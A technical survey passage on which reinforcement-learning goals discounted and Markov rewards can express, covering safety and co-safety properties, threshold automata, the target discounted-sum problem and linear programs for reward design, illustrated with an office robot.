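A learner that stops after finitely many steps usually has a policy that is only close to optimal, and a reward with the right optimal policies doesn't guarantee that such a policy is good for the goal. Suppose a building has only a hallway and a stairwell, and the robot starts in the hallway with two actions. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the policies that are optimal under the stairwell penalty are also optimal for the goal □¬s, never entering the stairwell. If some action never leads from the hallway to the stairwell, always choosing it is best for both the reward and the goal. If both actions carry a risk, the robot eventually enters the stairwell with probability 1 under every policy, so all policies are equally bad for the goal.

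Now suppose one action keeps the robot in the hallway and the other sends it into the stairwell for one step. A robot that chooses the second action with probability 0.001 at each step in the hallway loses at most 0.01 in expected return at γ = 0.9, but it violates the goal with probability 1. Lowering 0.001 toward 0 brings the return arbitrarily close to optimal, but the probability of violation stays 1 as long as the robot has any chance of choosing that action. A learner that considered only deterministic positional policies would avoid this problem, because there are finitely many of them and the best return exceeds the next best by a fixed amount.

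Alur and colleagues state the requirement for a wider class of translations, which may change the environment as well as the reward. In a step-wise sampling-based reduction, the learner works in a modified environment that runs on top of the original simulator. At each step, the modified environment either moves without using the original simulator or takes one action in it and attaches extra information to the resulting state. It chooses between these options with probabilities that do not depend on P. The product of an environment and a reward machine is an example, with the machine's state as the extra information. The reduction also includes a function f that turns each policy for the modified environment into a policy for the original one.

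A reduction is robust if, for every environment and every ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0 such that

if π is within ε′ of the best expected return, then f(π) is within ε of the best probability of satisfying φ.

A robust reduction preserves optimality, because an optimal policy is within every ε′ of the best return, so its counterpart is within every ε of the best probability. The hallway example shows that a reduction can preserve optimality without being robust. Alur and colleagues prove that no robust reduction of this step-wise kind exists from safety properties to discounted rewards. Even when a reduction is robust, ε′ may depend on P, so a learner that does not know P may not know how close to optimal it has to get.

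One way to prove robustness is to show that a policy's score under the reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the goal, and that the best score equals the best probability. Any policy within ε of the best score is then within ε of the best probability. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves both for its long-run average rewards, so for those rewards ε′ can equal ε. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) guarantees near-optimality for a given product MDP, provided the user chooses suitable parameters.

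### Reproducing a whole ordering

Some users also care how poor policies are ranked. Abel and colleagues use the example of a grid with a goal square and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, it does not distinguish between walking into the fire and standing still. They therefore let the user supply an ordering of policies, or of runs of a fixed length, and say that a reward realises the ordering if the returns agree with every comparison in it. The user can instead supply a set of acceptable policies. In the strict version, all acceptable policies must be optimal and all others worse. In the looser version, acceptable policies may have different returns, as long as each is near-optimal and has a higher return than every unacceptable one.

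Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, also compare orderings. They argue that training often stops short of an optimal policy, and that a reward with the right ordering is then more likely to give a useful training signal. For a temporal goal, the natural ordering is by probability of success:

J_R(π₁) ≥ J_R(π₂) if and only if J_φ(π₁) ≥ J_φ(π₂).

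In the hallway example, the policy that never enters the stairwell satisfies the goal with probability 1, and every policy that enters with some fixed chance δ > 0 at each step satisfies it with probability 0. The discounted return changes continuously with δ. If all the policies with δ > 0 have the same return, the policy with δ = 0 must have it too, so no discounted reward reproduces the ordering. Subramani and colleagues use this continuity to prove that LTL can express orderings that discounted reward machines cannot. Discounted rewards can also express orderings that LTL cannot. LTL scores each run as 0 or 1, so it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. A discounted reward can rank a delivery at step 3 above one at step 10, and both above no delivery.

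Subramani and colleagues compare what two formalisms can express "in all environments", but they allow a different reward in each environment. This is a weaker requirement than having one reward for all of them. Abel and colleagues prove that, with Markov rewards, some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

The table lists what a discounted reward that meets each standard also guarantees, and what it can still get wrong.

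| Standard | Also guarantees | Does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-return runs are the satisfying runs | a threshold; optimal policies wherever some policy succeeds with probability 1 | optimal policies where success is uncertain |
| Threshold on the return | none of the others | optimal policies, even in a known environment |
| Optimal policies in one known environment | none of the others | optimal policies under other probabilities |
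| Optimal policies for all transition probabilities | optimal policies in each environment with the same states, actions and labels | good results from near-optimal policies |
| One label-reading machine for every environment | all the others, for omega-regular goals | – |
| Near-optimal for the reward implies near-optimal for the goal | optimal policies in the same environments | the right order among poor policies |
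| Whole ordering of policies by probability of success | optimal policies in the same environment | the right ordering under other probabilities |

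## Which sets of single runs a discounted reward can pick out

If chance plays no part, the robot's owner can judge a reward by comparing single runs. Suppose the rewards are bounded, meaning that they all lie between two fixed numbers. Then the satisfying runs can be exactly the highest-return runs if and only if the goal is a safety property. A threshold on the return can also express co-safety properties such as ◇d. But no bounded reward separates the runs that satisfy □◇c from the rest, either by highest return or by a threshold. These limits hold even if each reward depends on the whole run so far.

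### The best runs form a safety property

After t steps, the rest of a run can change its return by at most (r_max − r_min) · γ^t / (1 − γ). This bound is the same for all runs and shrinks to 0 as t grows, so the return is uniformly continuous. This means that for any margin, there is a t such that any two runs that agree for the first t steps have returns within that margin of each other.

Let M be the highest return, and take a run whose return is M − δ, with δ above 0.

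1. Choose t so large that the bound is smaller than δ.
2. Every run with the same first t steps then has a return below (M − δ) + δ = M.
3. So the first t steps already prove that the run is not one of the best.

Every run outside the set of best runs has a prefix that no continuation can turn into a best run, so the set is a safety property. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, if a run's discounted return is 0.5 below the best, no continuation of its first 29 steps can reach the best return.

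Some run always achieves the highest return, because each step allows only finitely many combinations of labels. To see this, consider a sequence of runs whose returns approach the least upper bound. Infinitely many of them share the same step 0, infinitely many of those also share the same step 1, and so on. By continuity, the run made of these shared steps has a return equal to that bound. No bounded reward can therefore express a goal that no run satisfies.

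The theorem rules out ◇d, because the runs with a delivery do not form a closed set.

The failure is worse for □◇c, because any bounded reward that doesn't give all runs the same return ranks some violating run strictly above some satisfying run. If two runs have different returns, we can change the one with the higher return so that from some point on it leaves the charger forever, and the other so that from some point on it stays on the charger forever. If both changes come late enough, they barely affect the returns and the order stays the same, but the run with the higher return now violates □◇c and the other satisfies it. The same argument works for ◇□p.

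Suppose the owner gives a reward of 1 for each step at the charger, with γ = 0.9. A robot that visits the charger at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on forever has a return of about 1.54. A robot that spends steps 0 and 1 at the charger and never comes back has a return of 1.9.

This reward expresses □c, a much stricter goal than □◇c. Its best run, in which the robot sits on the charger forever, also satisfies □◇c. That may be enough for an owner who needs only one good run and whose robot can reach the charger at once and stay there.

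### A penalty for the first proof of violation

Conversely, every safety property that at least one run satisfies is the set of best runs for some bounded reward. The owner pays −1 at the first step where the prefix makes violation certain, and 0 at every other step. The derivation has two cases:

- A satisfying run has no such prefix, so its return is 0.
- A violating run has one, by the definition of a safety property. If it first occurs at step T, the return is −γ^T, which is below 0.

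Since at least one run satisfies the goal, the highest return is 0, and only satisfying runs reach it. An impossible goal would trigger the penalty at step 0 on every run, so all runs would have the same return, −1.

For "no delivery before pickup", ¬d W k, the reward machine gives a penalty at the first delivery that comes before any pickup. A small machine is enough, because its state only has to record whether a pickup has happened and whether the penalty has already been given. A reward machine is also enough for any other omega-regular safety property. The property's deterministic automaton has a dead state for violations, and the machine gives a reward of −1 when the run enters that state.

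Boker and colleagues describe a similar score, called discounted safety. A satisfying run scores 1, and a violating run's score depends on the length n of the shortest prefix that proves the violation. Their printed formula gives a violating run 2^(−n), but this cannot be right, because a run would score closer to 0 the later its violation came, yet score 1 if it had no violation. If a violating run instead gets 1 − 2^(−n), the score rises toward 1 as the violation comes later, as intended.

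An owner who already has a reward machine can also work out which goal its best runs satisfy:

1. For each state q of the machine, compute V(q), the highest return obtainable from q onwards.
2. Keep a transition from q to q′ with reward r if r + γ·V(q′) = V(q), and delete it otherwise.
3. The best runs are exactly those that use only the remaining transitions.

This works because each deleted transition carries a fixed loss, V(q) − r − γ·V(q′), that the robot can never recover. A run's return falls short of the highest return by exactly the sum of these losses, each multiplied by γ^t, where t is the step at which it occurs. For example, the machine that gives a reward of 1 for each step at the charger has a single state, with V = 10 at γ = 0.9. The transition for a step at the charger is kept because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while the transition for a step elsewhere is deleted because it gives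 only 9. The remaining transition forms an automaton for □c. In general, the best runs of a finite reward machine always form an omega-regular safety property, whatever γ is.

### Thresholds on the return

The same derivation applies to a threshold η. If a run's return is below η, a long enough prefix guarantees this however the run continues. The runs with a return of at least η therefore form a closed set, or safety property. If a run's return is strictly above η, a long enough prefix guarantees that too, so these runs form an open set, or co-safety property.

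Every co-safety property can be expressed as a strict threshold on the discounted return. The owner gives a single reward of 1 at the first step where the prefix guarantees that the property holds, and requires a return above 0. For ◇d, the robot earns this reward at the first delivery. For h U d, it earns the reward then only if it has held the parcel until that point.

*On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) classifies the properties defined by comparing the discounted sum of a sequence of integer weights with a fixed number. The comparisons ≤, ≥ and = give safety properties, and <, > and ≠ give co-safety properties. The charger goal □◇c is neither a safety nor a co-safety property, so none of the six comparisons expresses it.

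A discounted return can preserve the information needed to tell whether a run is acceptable. Let γ = 1/3, with a reward of 1 for each step at the charger. If two runs first differ in their charger visits at step k, the run with the visit gains γ^k, and the other can recover at most half of that later. Each schedule of visits therefore has a different return, and in principle the owner could list the returns of the runs that satisfy □◇c. But an agent that maximises return cannot use this list, because acceptable and unacceptable returns lie arbitrarily close together throughout the range, and knowing that one run has a higher return than another doesn't help determine whether either is acceptable.

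### Scores that are both safe and co-safe

Boker and colleagues prove a general theorem about scores, where a score is any rule that assigns a number to each run. A score is safe if the monitor can refute any false claim that a run scores at least v after seeing finitely many steps of the run. It is co-safe if the same is true of claims that a run scores at most v.

Their examples are about response times, which make sense for the robot's office too:

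- The shortest response time in a run is safe. A grant after two steps refutes the claim that every grant took at least five.
- The longest response time is co-safe, because a request that has waited for six steps refutes the claim that no request waits for more than five.
- The long-run average response time is neither, since finitely many responses do not affect it.

A score is discounting if, for every ε > 0, there is an n such that any two runs that agree for n steps have scores within ε of each other. The theorem is that a real-valued score is discounting if and only if it is both safe and co-safe. Safety means that after a long enough prefix of a run, no continuation can score much higher than the run itself, and co-safety means that none can score much lower. Together they make the score continuous. Because each step allows only finitely many combinations of labels, the Heine–Cantor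 theorem then gives one n for each ε that works for every run.

The longest response time is not discounting, because a single request that waits a thousand steps can raise it sharply no matter how late the request comes.

Boker and colleagues also show that a real-valued score is safe exactly when every goal "score at least v" is a safety property, and co-safe exactly when every goal "score above v" is a co-safety property. The limits on thresholds therefore do not depend on the weights being γ^t. If the owner used any other fixed weights with a finite sum, such as 1/(t + 1)², the far future would still count for less and less, and no threshold would pick out exactly the runs that satisfy □◇c.

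The theorem covers discounted-sum automata, which are finite-state machines that have a number on each transition and score a run by the discounted sum of those numbers. If the machine is nondeterministic, the run's score is the best value over all the machine's possible choices. Boker and colleagues prove that every discounted-sum automaton, deterministic or not, is discounting. A reward machine that reads labels is the deterministic case, and making it nondeterministic would still not allow a threshold on its score to express □◇c.

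### Rewards that grow without limit

An automaton has finitely many transitions, so its rewards are bounded. Without a bound, the limits change.

The best runs still form a safety property if the rewards grow moderately over time. For example, if the reward at step t can be anything from 0 to t + 1, the total is at most 100 at γ = 0.9, and the amount that later rewards can add approaches zero as the run goes on. The return is therefore still uniformly continuous. The argument fails only if the rewards can grow about as fast as the discount shrinks them.

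The rewards that cancel the discount for a delivery with a deadline also work without a deadline, if they can grow without bound. The reward for the first b is γ^(−T), where T is the step at which it happens, so the return is exactly 1 if b ever happens and 0 otherwise. The best runs are therefore those that satisfy ◇b, a set that no bounded reward can pick out. At γ = 0.9, the reward is about 37,600 at step 100, and from step 6,737 it is too large for the standard 64-bit floating-point format.

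A similar reward works for □◇b. The owner gives a reward of γ^(−T) · 2^(−k) for the k-th b, where T is again the step at which it happens. After discounting, the first b adds 1/2 to the return, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, no matter when they happen. A run with exactly n of them has a return of 1 − 2^(−n), and a run with infinitely many has a return of 1, so the best runs are exactly those that satisfy □◇b.

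For a robot that reaches the charger at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on, the rewards at γ = 0.9 are about 1.43, 2.06 and 2.95, growing by 43% per visit. Computing these rewards also requires tracking the step count T and the visit count k, which can both grow without bound, so no finite reward machine can implement them.

Persistence goals fail even with unbounded rewards, as long as the discounted sum converges on every run. Suppose the runs that satisfy ◇□b were exactly the best runs, with return M. A violating run with the same return would then exist, and the derivation constructs it step by step:

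1. Keep b true until the discounted rewards so far add up to more than M − 1. This must happen eventually, because a run with b forever has return M.
2. Make b false for one step, then keep it true until the sum exceeds M − 1/2. This must happen too, because one failure of b does not stop a run from satisfying ◇□b.
3. Make b false for another step, wait until the sum exceeds M − 1/3, and continue in the same way forever.

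On the resulting run, b fails infinitely often, so the run violates ◇□b. But its partial sums keep coming back to within any given distance of M. Since they converge, their limit is at least M, so the violating run is one of the best.

More generally, a run is best exactly when, for every positive whole number m, its sum so far exceeds M − 1/m infinitely often. Each of these conditions is a recurrence property, so the runs that satisfy it form a countable intersection of open sets. The set of best runs is therefore also a countable intersection of open sets, but the set of runs satisfying ◇□b is not.

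A strict threshold can express persistence, which requires that b be false only finitely often. When b is false for the k-th time, at step T, the reward is −γ^(−T) · 2^(−k), and all other rewards are zero. The goal is met if the return is above −1. Finitely many failures leave the return above −1, and infinitely many make it exactly −1.

The table lists the goals that each test on the return can express.

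| Test on the return | Bounded rewards | Unbounded rewards with a convergent sum |
|---|---|---|
| The return is the highest possible | safety properties that some run satisfies | recurrence properties |
| The return is at least η | safety properties | recurrence properties |
| The return is above η | co-safety properties | persistence properties |

The upper right entry includes goals that no run satisfies, because unbounded rewards may have no highest return. If a first delivery at step T is worth 1 − 2^(−T) after discounting, a later delivery is always better, so no run is best. Even unbounded rewards cannot express the reactivity goal □◇r → □◇g ("if requests never stop, grants never stop"), because it is neither a recurrence nor a persistence property.

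### Threshold goals that no finite automaton recognises

Every omega-regular safety property can be expressed as a threshold on a discounted reward, though some thresholds on bounded rewards give goals that are not omega-regular. Whether a threshold gives an omega-regular goal depends partly on the discount factor γ, in particular on whether 1/γ is a whole number.

Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi (2018), in *Comparator Automata in Quantitative Verification*, study automata that read two sequences of numbers side by side and decide which has the larger discounted sum. They prove that, for rational 1/γ, a Büchi automaton can do this exactly when 1/γ is a whole number. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi extend the construction to comparisons with a fixed rational threshold.

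The construction is easiest to follow by tracking a run's need, which is the return still required from now on to reach the threshold. If the need is x and the next reward is r, the new need is (x − r)/γ. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step at the charger, with γ = 1/2, and the goal is a return of at least 1. The robot can earn a return of at most 2 from any point on.

- The need starts at 1. If the robot is at the charger at step 0, the need drops to 0 and success is certain. Otherwise, the need rises to 2.
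- A need of 2 is the most the robot can still meet, so it must be at the charger at every step from now on. Each visit leaves the need at 2.
- A single step elsewhere raises the need to 4, and failure is certain.

A four-state automaton is enough for the goal c ∨ ○□c, which requires being at the charger at step 0 or at every step after it. When the rewards and 1/γ are whole numbers, each update multiplies the need, a fraction, by a whole number, so its denominator never grows. While the outcome is undecided, the need also stays within a bounded range. Only finitely many fractions in that range have a denominator no larger than the starting one, so the automaton is finite.

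At γ = 0.9, each update multiplies by 10/9 instead. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger proved that no omega-automaton recognises the goal "a return of at least 1" for this discount factor, and the needs show why:

1. The robot can keep the outcome open forever. It stays away from the charger when its need is 9 or less and visits when its need is above 9, which keeps the need between 0 and 10.
2. If it follows this rule from a need of x, it earns exactly x. After t steps, the part it has not yet earned is γ^t times its current need, and this shrinks to 0.
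3. Along such a run the need never repeats. It starts at 1, and after t steps it is a fraction in lowest terms with denominator 9^t.
4. Two prefixes with different needs x < y must lead to different states of a deterministic automaton. If both continue with a run that earns exactly x, the first reaches the threshold and the second does not.

An automaton for this goal would therefore need infinitely many states. Allowing nondeterminism would not change this, because every omega-regular goal has a deterministic Rabin automaton.

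The argument needs rewards whose possible returns fill an interval. Rewards of 0 and 1 do this when γ is at least 1/2. For smaller discount factors, Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi use more reward values. For γ = 0.4, for example, they use rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with a threshold of 2. They again find a run whose prefixes all leave the outcome open. If two of these prefixes led to the same state of an automaton, 1/γ would solve a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and a leading coefficient of −1. Every rational solution of such an equation is a whole number, so 1/γ = 2.5 cannot be a solution.

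Some thresholds still give omega-regular goals at γ = 0.9. For any finite reward machine, the highest possible return does, and so does any isolated threshold, meaning one with a gap around it that contains no returns. With an isolated threshold, once later rewards can't change the return by more than the width of the gap, whether the run meets the threshold is settled, so the goal depends only on a fixed number of opening steps.

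A threshold that an automaton can check has practical advantages. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi study games in which one player tries to keep a discounted cost below a limit, such as a battery's capacity, while the other tries to exceed it. If 1/γ is a whole number, they can combine the game with the threshold automaton and solve the combined game in time proportional to the size of the original, for fixed weights and threshold. They tested this on about 290 games with γ = 1/2, some with more than 50,000 states. The standard method of computing the optimal cost solved only games with fewer than 200 states, while theirs also solved much larger ones. Their method can also add any omega-regular goal, so a user can ask for a strategy that stays within the battery limit and returns to the charger infinitely often.

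Requiring 1/γ to be a whole number above 1 makes the horizon very short, because γ can then be at most 1/2. With γ = 1/2 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything from step 10 onwards can change the return by at most 0.002. Reinforcement learning typically uses discount factors such as 0.9 and 0.99, which don't meet this requirement.

### An open problem about discounted sums

The universality problem is to decide whether an automaton gives every run a score of at least v. For deterministic discounted-sum automata, which include reward machines, Chalupa and colleagues note that the problem is solvable in polynomial time. For nondeterministic ones, there is a known algorithm if 1/γ is a whole number, but otherwise nobody knows whether one exists. Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues (2025) call this a major open problem in *Quantitative Language Automata*.

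Part of the difficulty is the target discounted-sum problem, which is to decide, given a rational discount factor γ, two rational rewards and a rational target t, whether some infinite sequence of the two rewards has a discounted sum of exactly t. *The target discounted-sum problem* (Boker, Henzinger and Otop, 2015) solved several cases, including the one where 1/γ is a whole number and the one where the sequence must end in a repeating cycle.

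With rewards 0 and 1 and γ = 2/5, at most one reward is possible at each step. The robot can earn at most 5/3 from any point on, so if the need (the discounted total still required) is 1 or more, the next reward must be 1. If it is 2/3 or less, the next reward must be 0, and a need between 2/3 and 1 can't be met. For a target of 1/2, the first few needs are 0.5, 1.25, 0.625 and 1.5625. After 12 steps the need is about 0.787, so no sequence hits the target. For other targets, the need might return to an earlier value, in which case repeating the same choices forever hits the target. It might also go on forever without repeating or becoming impossible, in which case a sequence hits the target but this procedure never stops to confirm it.

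The 2025 version of *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* proves that if the target problem is undecidable, so is universality. An algorithm for universality would solve the target problem when applied to a nondeterministic automaton that chooses at the start whether to score a run by its return minus t or by t minus its return. The higher score is the distance between the return and t, which is above 0 on every run exactly when no run has return t.

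Both problems still appear to be open in late 2026. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), from May, describes the target problem as open, as does *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026), from September, which solves a probabilistic variant. In October, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results by an internal model. *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists 40 theoretical computer science topics, including new algorithms for mean-payoff games, where players compete over a long-run average, but none of the titles mentions discounted sums.

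## What a reward that sees only the current step can express

The rewards in the previous section could depend on everything the robot had done so far. Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Markov rewards cannot express some very simple tasks, even if the designer knows the environment exactly and chance plays no part.

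Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice may know far more about the environment than Bob, but she can tell him what she wants only through the reward. Her task takes one of the three forms mentioned earlier: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of runs of a fixed length. The orderings may leave some pairs unranked.

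The policies here are positional and deterministic, so each assigns a fixed action to each state. The main theorem is that, for each of the three types of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho restate it informally as a claim about every finite environment, which is too strong, because in an environment with one state Alice can express any set of acceptable actions by giving each a reward of 1.

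### Choosing a lane

Suppose the robot shuttles between the west and east ends of a hallway with a north lane and a south lane. At each end it chooses a lane for the next trip. It has four policies, NN, SS, NS and SN, where the first letter is its lane from the west end and the second its lane from the east end. The office manager doesn't mind which lane the robot uses, as long as it is always the same one, so only NN and SS are acceptable. This is Abel and colleagues' main counterexample with the actions renamed.

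If the robot starts at the west end, the return of each policy is its reward for a trip from the west plus γ times its reward for a trip from the east, all divided by 1 − γ². It follows that

V(NN) + V(SS) = V(NS) + V(SN),

because both sides contain the same four rewards with the same weights. If NN and SS both had higher returns than NS and SN, the left side would be larger. So no Markov reward expresses the task, whatever the discount factor.

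The equation also shows that if three of the policies are optimal, the fourth must be too. Suppose the manager objects only to SS, because the south lane gets too crowded if the robot uses it in both directions. If NN, NS and SN have equal returns, SS must have the same return. A reward can still meet the looser standard, which lets acceptable policies have different returns. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each trip in the north lane, the returns are 10 for NN, 5.26 for NS, 4.74 for SN and 0 for SS.

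Keeping to one lane is also a temporal goal, specifically a safety property, because the first change of lane violates it. An owner who needs only one good policy can reward trips in the north lane, which makes NN optimal, and NN satisfies the goal. But no Markov reward allows either lane while ruling out changes between them.

### Counting discounted visits

The lane example is a case of a general limit, which comes from how a policy's return depends on its visits. For a policy π, let

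ρ_π(s, a) = Σ γ^t · Pr(the robot is in state s at step t and takes action a),

where the sum runs over all steps t. This is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The expected return is then

J_R(π) = Σ R(s, a) · ρ_π(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. (If the reward also depends on the next state, R(s, a) is its average over the possible next states.) The return is therefore a linear function of the visits. At γ = 0.9, the visits in the lane example are:

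| Policy | North from west | South from west | North from east | South from east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| SS | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |
| NS | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| SN | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |

These rows are points in four-dimensional space that form the corners of a rectangle, with NN opposite SS. Policies that choose lanes at random lie on its sides or inside it.

In any finite environment, the possible visits form a polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in more dimensions. Its points are the non-negative solutions of one equation per state, which sets the total visits to s′ equal to γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · ρ(s, a), plus 1 if s′ is the start state. Every corner comes from a deterministic positional policy. A Markov reward defines a direction in this space, and the optimal policies are those whose visits lie furthest in that direction. Their visits form a face of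 the polytope, which for the rectangle means a single corner, a side or the whole rectangle. Two opposite corners are not a face, and neither are three corners. However, a straight line can separate three corners from the fourth, so the looser standard works when only SS is unacceptable.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that if the agent can reach every state under every policy, a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward exactly when it contains all the policies that use only allowed actions, given some list of allowed actions for each state. The designer can express such a set with a reward of −1 for each action that is not on the list and 0 for the rest. The converse holds because whether an action is optimal in a state does not depend on which optimal actions the agent takes elsewhere. No Markov reward can make playing rock,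 paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be optimal too.

Two policies with the same visits have the same expected return under every Markov reward. For example, one robot tosses a coin before its first trip and keeps to the chosen lane from then on, while another tosses a coin before every trip. Both have visits of 2.63 for each lane from the west and 2.37 from the east, but the first robot keeps to one lane with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. A Markov reward on these states therefore cannot rank policies by their chance of satisfying even this safety property.

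Every face has a corner, so some deterministic positional policy is always optimal for a Markov reward. This rules out any goal that the robot can satisfy only by varying its choice in the same state. Suppose the hallway has the charger at one end and a desk at the other, the robot returns to the middle after each trip, and it must visit both ends infinitely often. A deterministic positional policy always turns the same way from the middle. Every Markov reward therefore has an optimal policy that never visits one of the two ends, although a robot that alternates satisfies the goal with certainty. Markov rewards fail here even by the weakest policy standard, which requires only that reward-optimal policies be good for the goal in one known environment.

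### A linear program that finds the reward

Because returns are linear in the rewards, Alice can find a suitable reward, or prove that none exists, by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues use these steps:

1. List the "fringe", meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
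2. Compute the discounted visits of the acceptable policies and the fringe policies.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to have a return lower by at least ε.
4. Maximise ε, with the rewards in a fixed range so that scaling them up does not inflate it. If the largest ε is above 0, the solution is a suitable reward. Otherwise no Markov reward works.

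For the lanes, the fringe is NS and SN. The constraints require each to have a return at least ε below the common return of NN and SS. Adding the two constraints and using V(NN) + V(SS) = V(NS) + V(SN) gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the program correctly reports that no such reward exists.

Comparing acceptable policies with the fringe is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. These changes cannot lead from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable one, since they would have to pass through the fringe, where returns are lower. All optimal policies are therefore acceptable. The changes that lead from an unacceptable policy to an optimal one must also pass through the fringe, so no unacceptable policy has a higher return than the best fringe policy. Checking only the fringe saves a lot of work, since with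 4 states and 3 actions there are 81 policies, but each has only 8 neighbours that differ in one state.

The running time is polynomial in the sizes of the environment and Alice's list. Orderings lead to similar programs, with one constraint per comparison, although a complete ordering of all policies is exponentially long. The problem for policy orderings becomes NP-hard if the rewards can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1.

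Alice can also combine the constraints from several known environments to look for one reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove that this can fail even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own. In their example, rewards depend only on the state, and Alice wants one action in state 1 and the other in state 2. These choices keep Bob in state 1 in one environment and in state 2 in the other, so the two environments need opposite rewards. If the reward can also depend on the action, Alice can avoid this conflict by penalising the unwanted actions directly.

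### How many tasks are expressible

Abel and colleagues tested whether such failures are rare by running the linear program on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. The default setting had 4 states, 3 actions, γ = 0.95, random transition probabilities and two acceptable policies. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no Markov reward. More tasks were expressible under the looser standard than under the strict one, and fewer were expressible when the acceptable policies were more numerous or less alike.

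The list of allowed actions explains the last two trends, and gives exact numbers for the strict standard when every state is reachable under every policy. A set of two acceptable policies is expressible only if they differ in exactly one state. With 81 policies, each policy has 80 possible partners and 8 of them meet this condition, or 10% of pairs. Each of the four states has 7 non-empty lists of allowed actions, so 7⁴ = 2,401 sets of policies are expressible, out of about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Most of those 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets are arbitrary collections that nobody would want as a task, so the tiny fraction is weak evidence of how often Markov rewards fail in practice.

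In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues used the linear program to design a reward for a 4-by-3 grid with a fire and a goal square. Each move went sideways with probability 0.35. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, they aimed in a safe direction and relied on a sideways slip to make progress. Abel and colleagues trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state, for 250 episodes of 10 steps, and repeated this 50 times. With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly short of a perfect match with the acceptable policies, because slightly different policies are optimal under that reward. Alice had to know the right policies before she could compute the designed reward, so the comparison doesn't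 show that designed rewards are better in general.

### Five axioms for a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over what happens, not over policies. The designer compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories. The first four axioms come from the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
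- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u on histories such that better lotteries have higher expected utility. This already gives a reward that depends on the whole history, because each step can earn the change in u that it causes. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It states that for every step x and any two lotteries A and B, the designer is indifferent between these two mixtures:

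- x followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(x)), and B otherwise;
- x followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(x)), and A otherwise.

Here γ(x) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. In terms of utility, the axiom becomes

u(x·A) − u(x·B) = γ(x) · (u(A) − u(B)),

where x·A means x followed by A. Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the gap between them by γ(x), so it never reverses their order.

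The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the current step, such that

u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x) · u(h)

for every history h, with u = 0 for the empty history. To derive this from the axioms, set r(x) = u(x), A = h and B = the empty history in the equation for the gap. For the converse, subtract the formula for one future from the formula for another, and r(x) cancels.

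The lane task violates the fifth axiom. After a trip in the north lane, another north trip is better than a south trip, but after a trip in the south lane, a north trip is worse. Under the axiom, an earlier trip can only shrink the gap between the two options, not reverse their order. Abel and colleagues also give a counterexample in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case before stating their axioms, because their framework treats two policies that produce the same histories as equally good.

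### Maximising the chance that b ever happens

The goal ◇b, such as making a delivery, satisfies all five axioms if the discount can vary. Let u(h) be 1 if b occurs in the history h and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a lottery is then the probability that b occurs, so the first four axioms hold. For the fifth, there are two kinds of step:

- If b does not occur at step x, then u(x·h) = u(h), which gives r(x) = 0 and γ(x) = 1.
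- If b occurs at step x, then u(x·h) = 1 whatever follows, which gives r(x) = 1 and γ(x) = 0.

The sum of rewards up to step n is then 1 if b has occurred by step n and 0 otherwise. The discount of 0 cancels all rewards after the first b, so it works as one bit of memory. The designer can get the same effect by ending the episode at b.

This solves the problem of the two delivery routes, where a fixed discount of 0.9 favoured the risky shortcut over the long way. With the varying discount, the expected total is 0.95 for the shortcut and 1 for the long way once both have had time to finish. The long way would have the higher total for any slip probability above 0. Bowling and colleagues compare policies by their expected totals up to step n, for all sufficiently large n. So if two policies are both certain to deliver eventually, the one more likely to have delivered by each late step ranks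 higher, even though ◇b ranks them equally.

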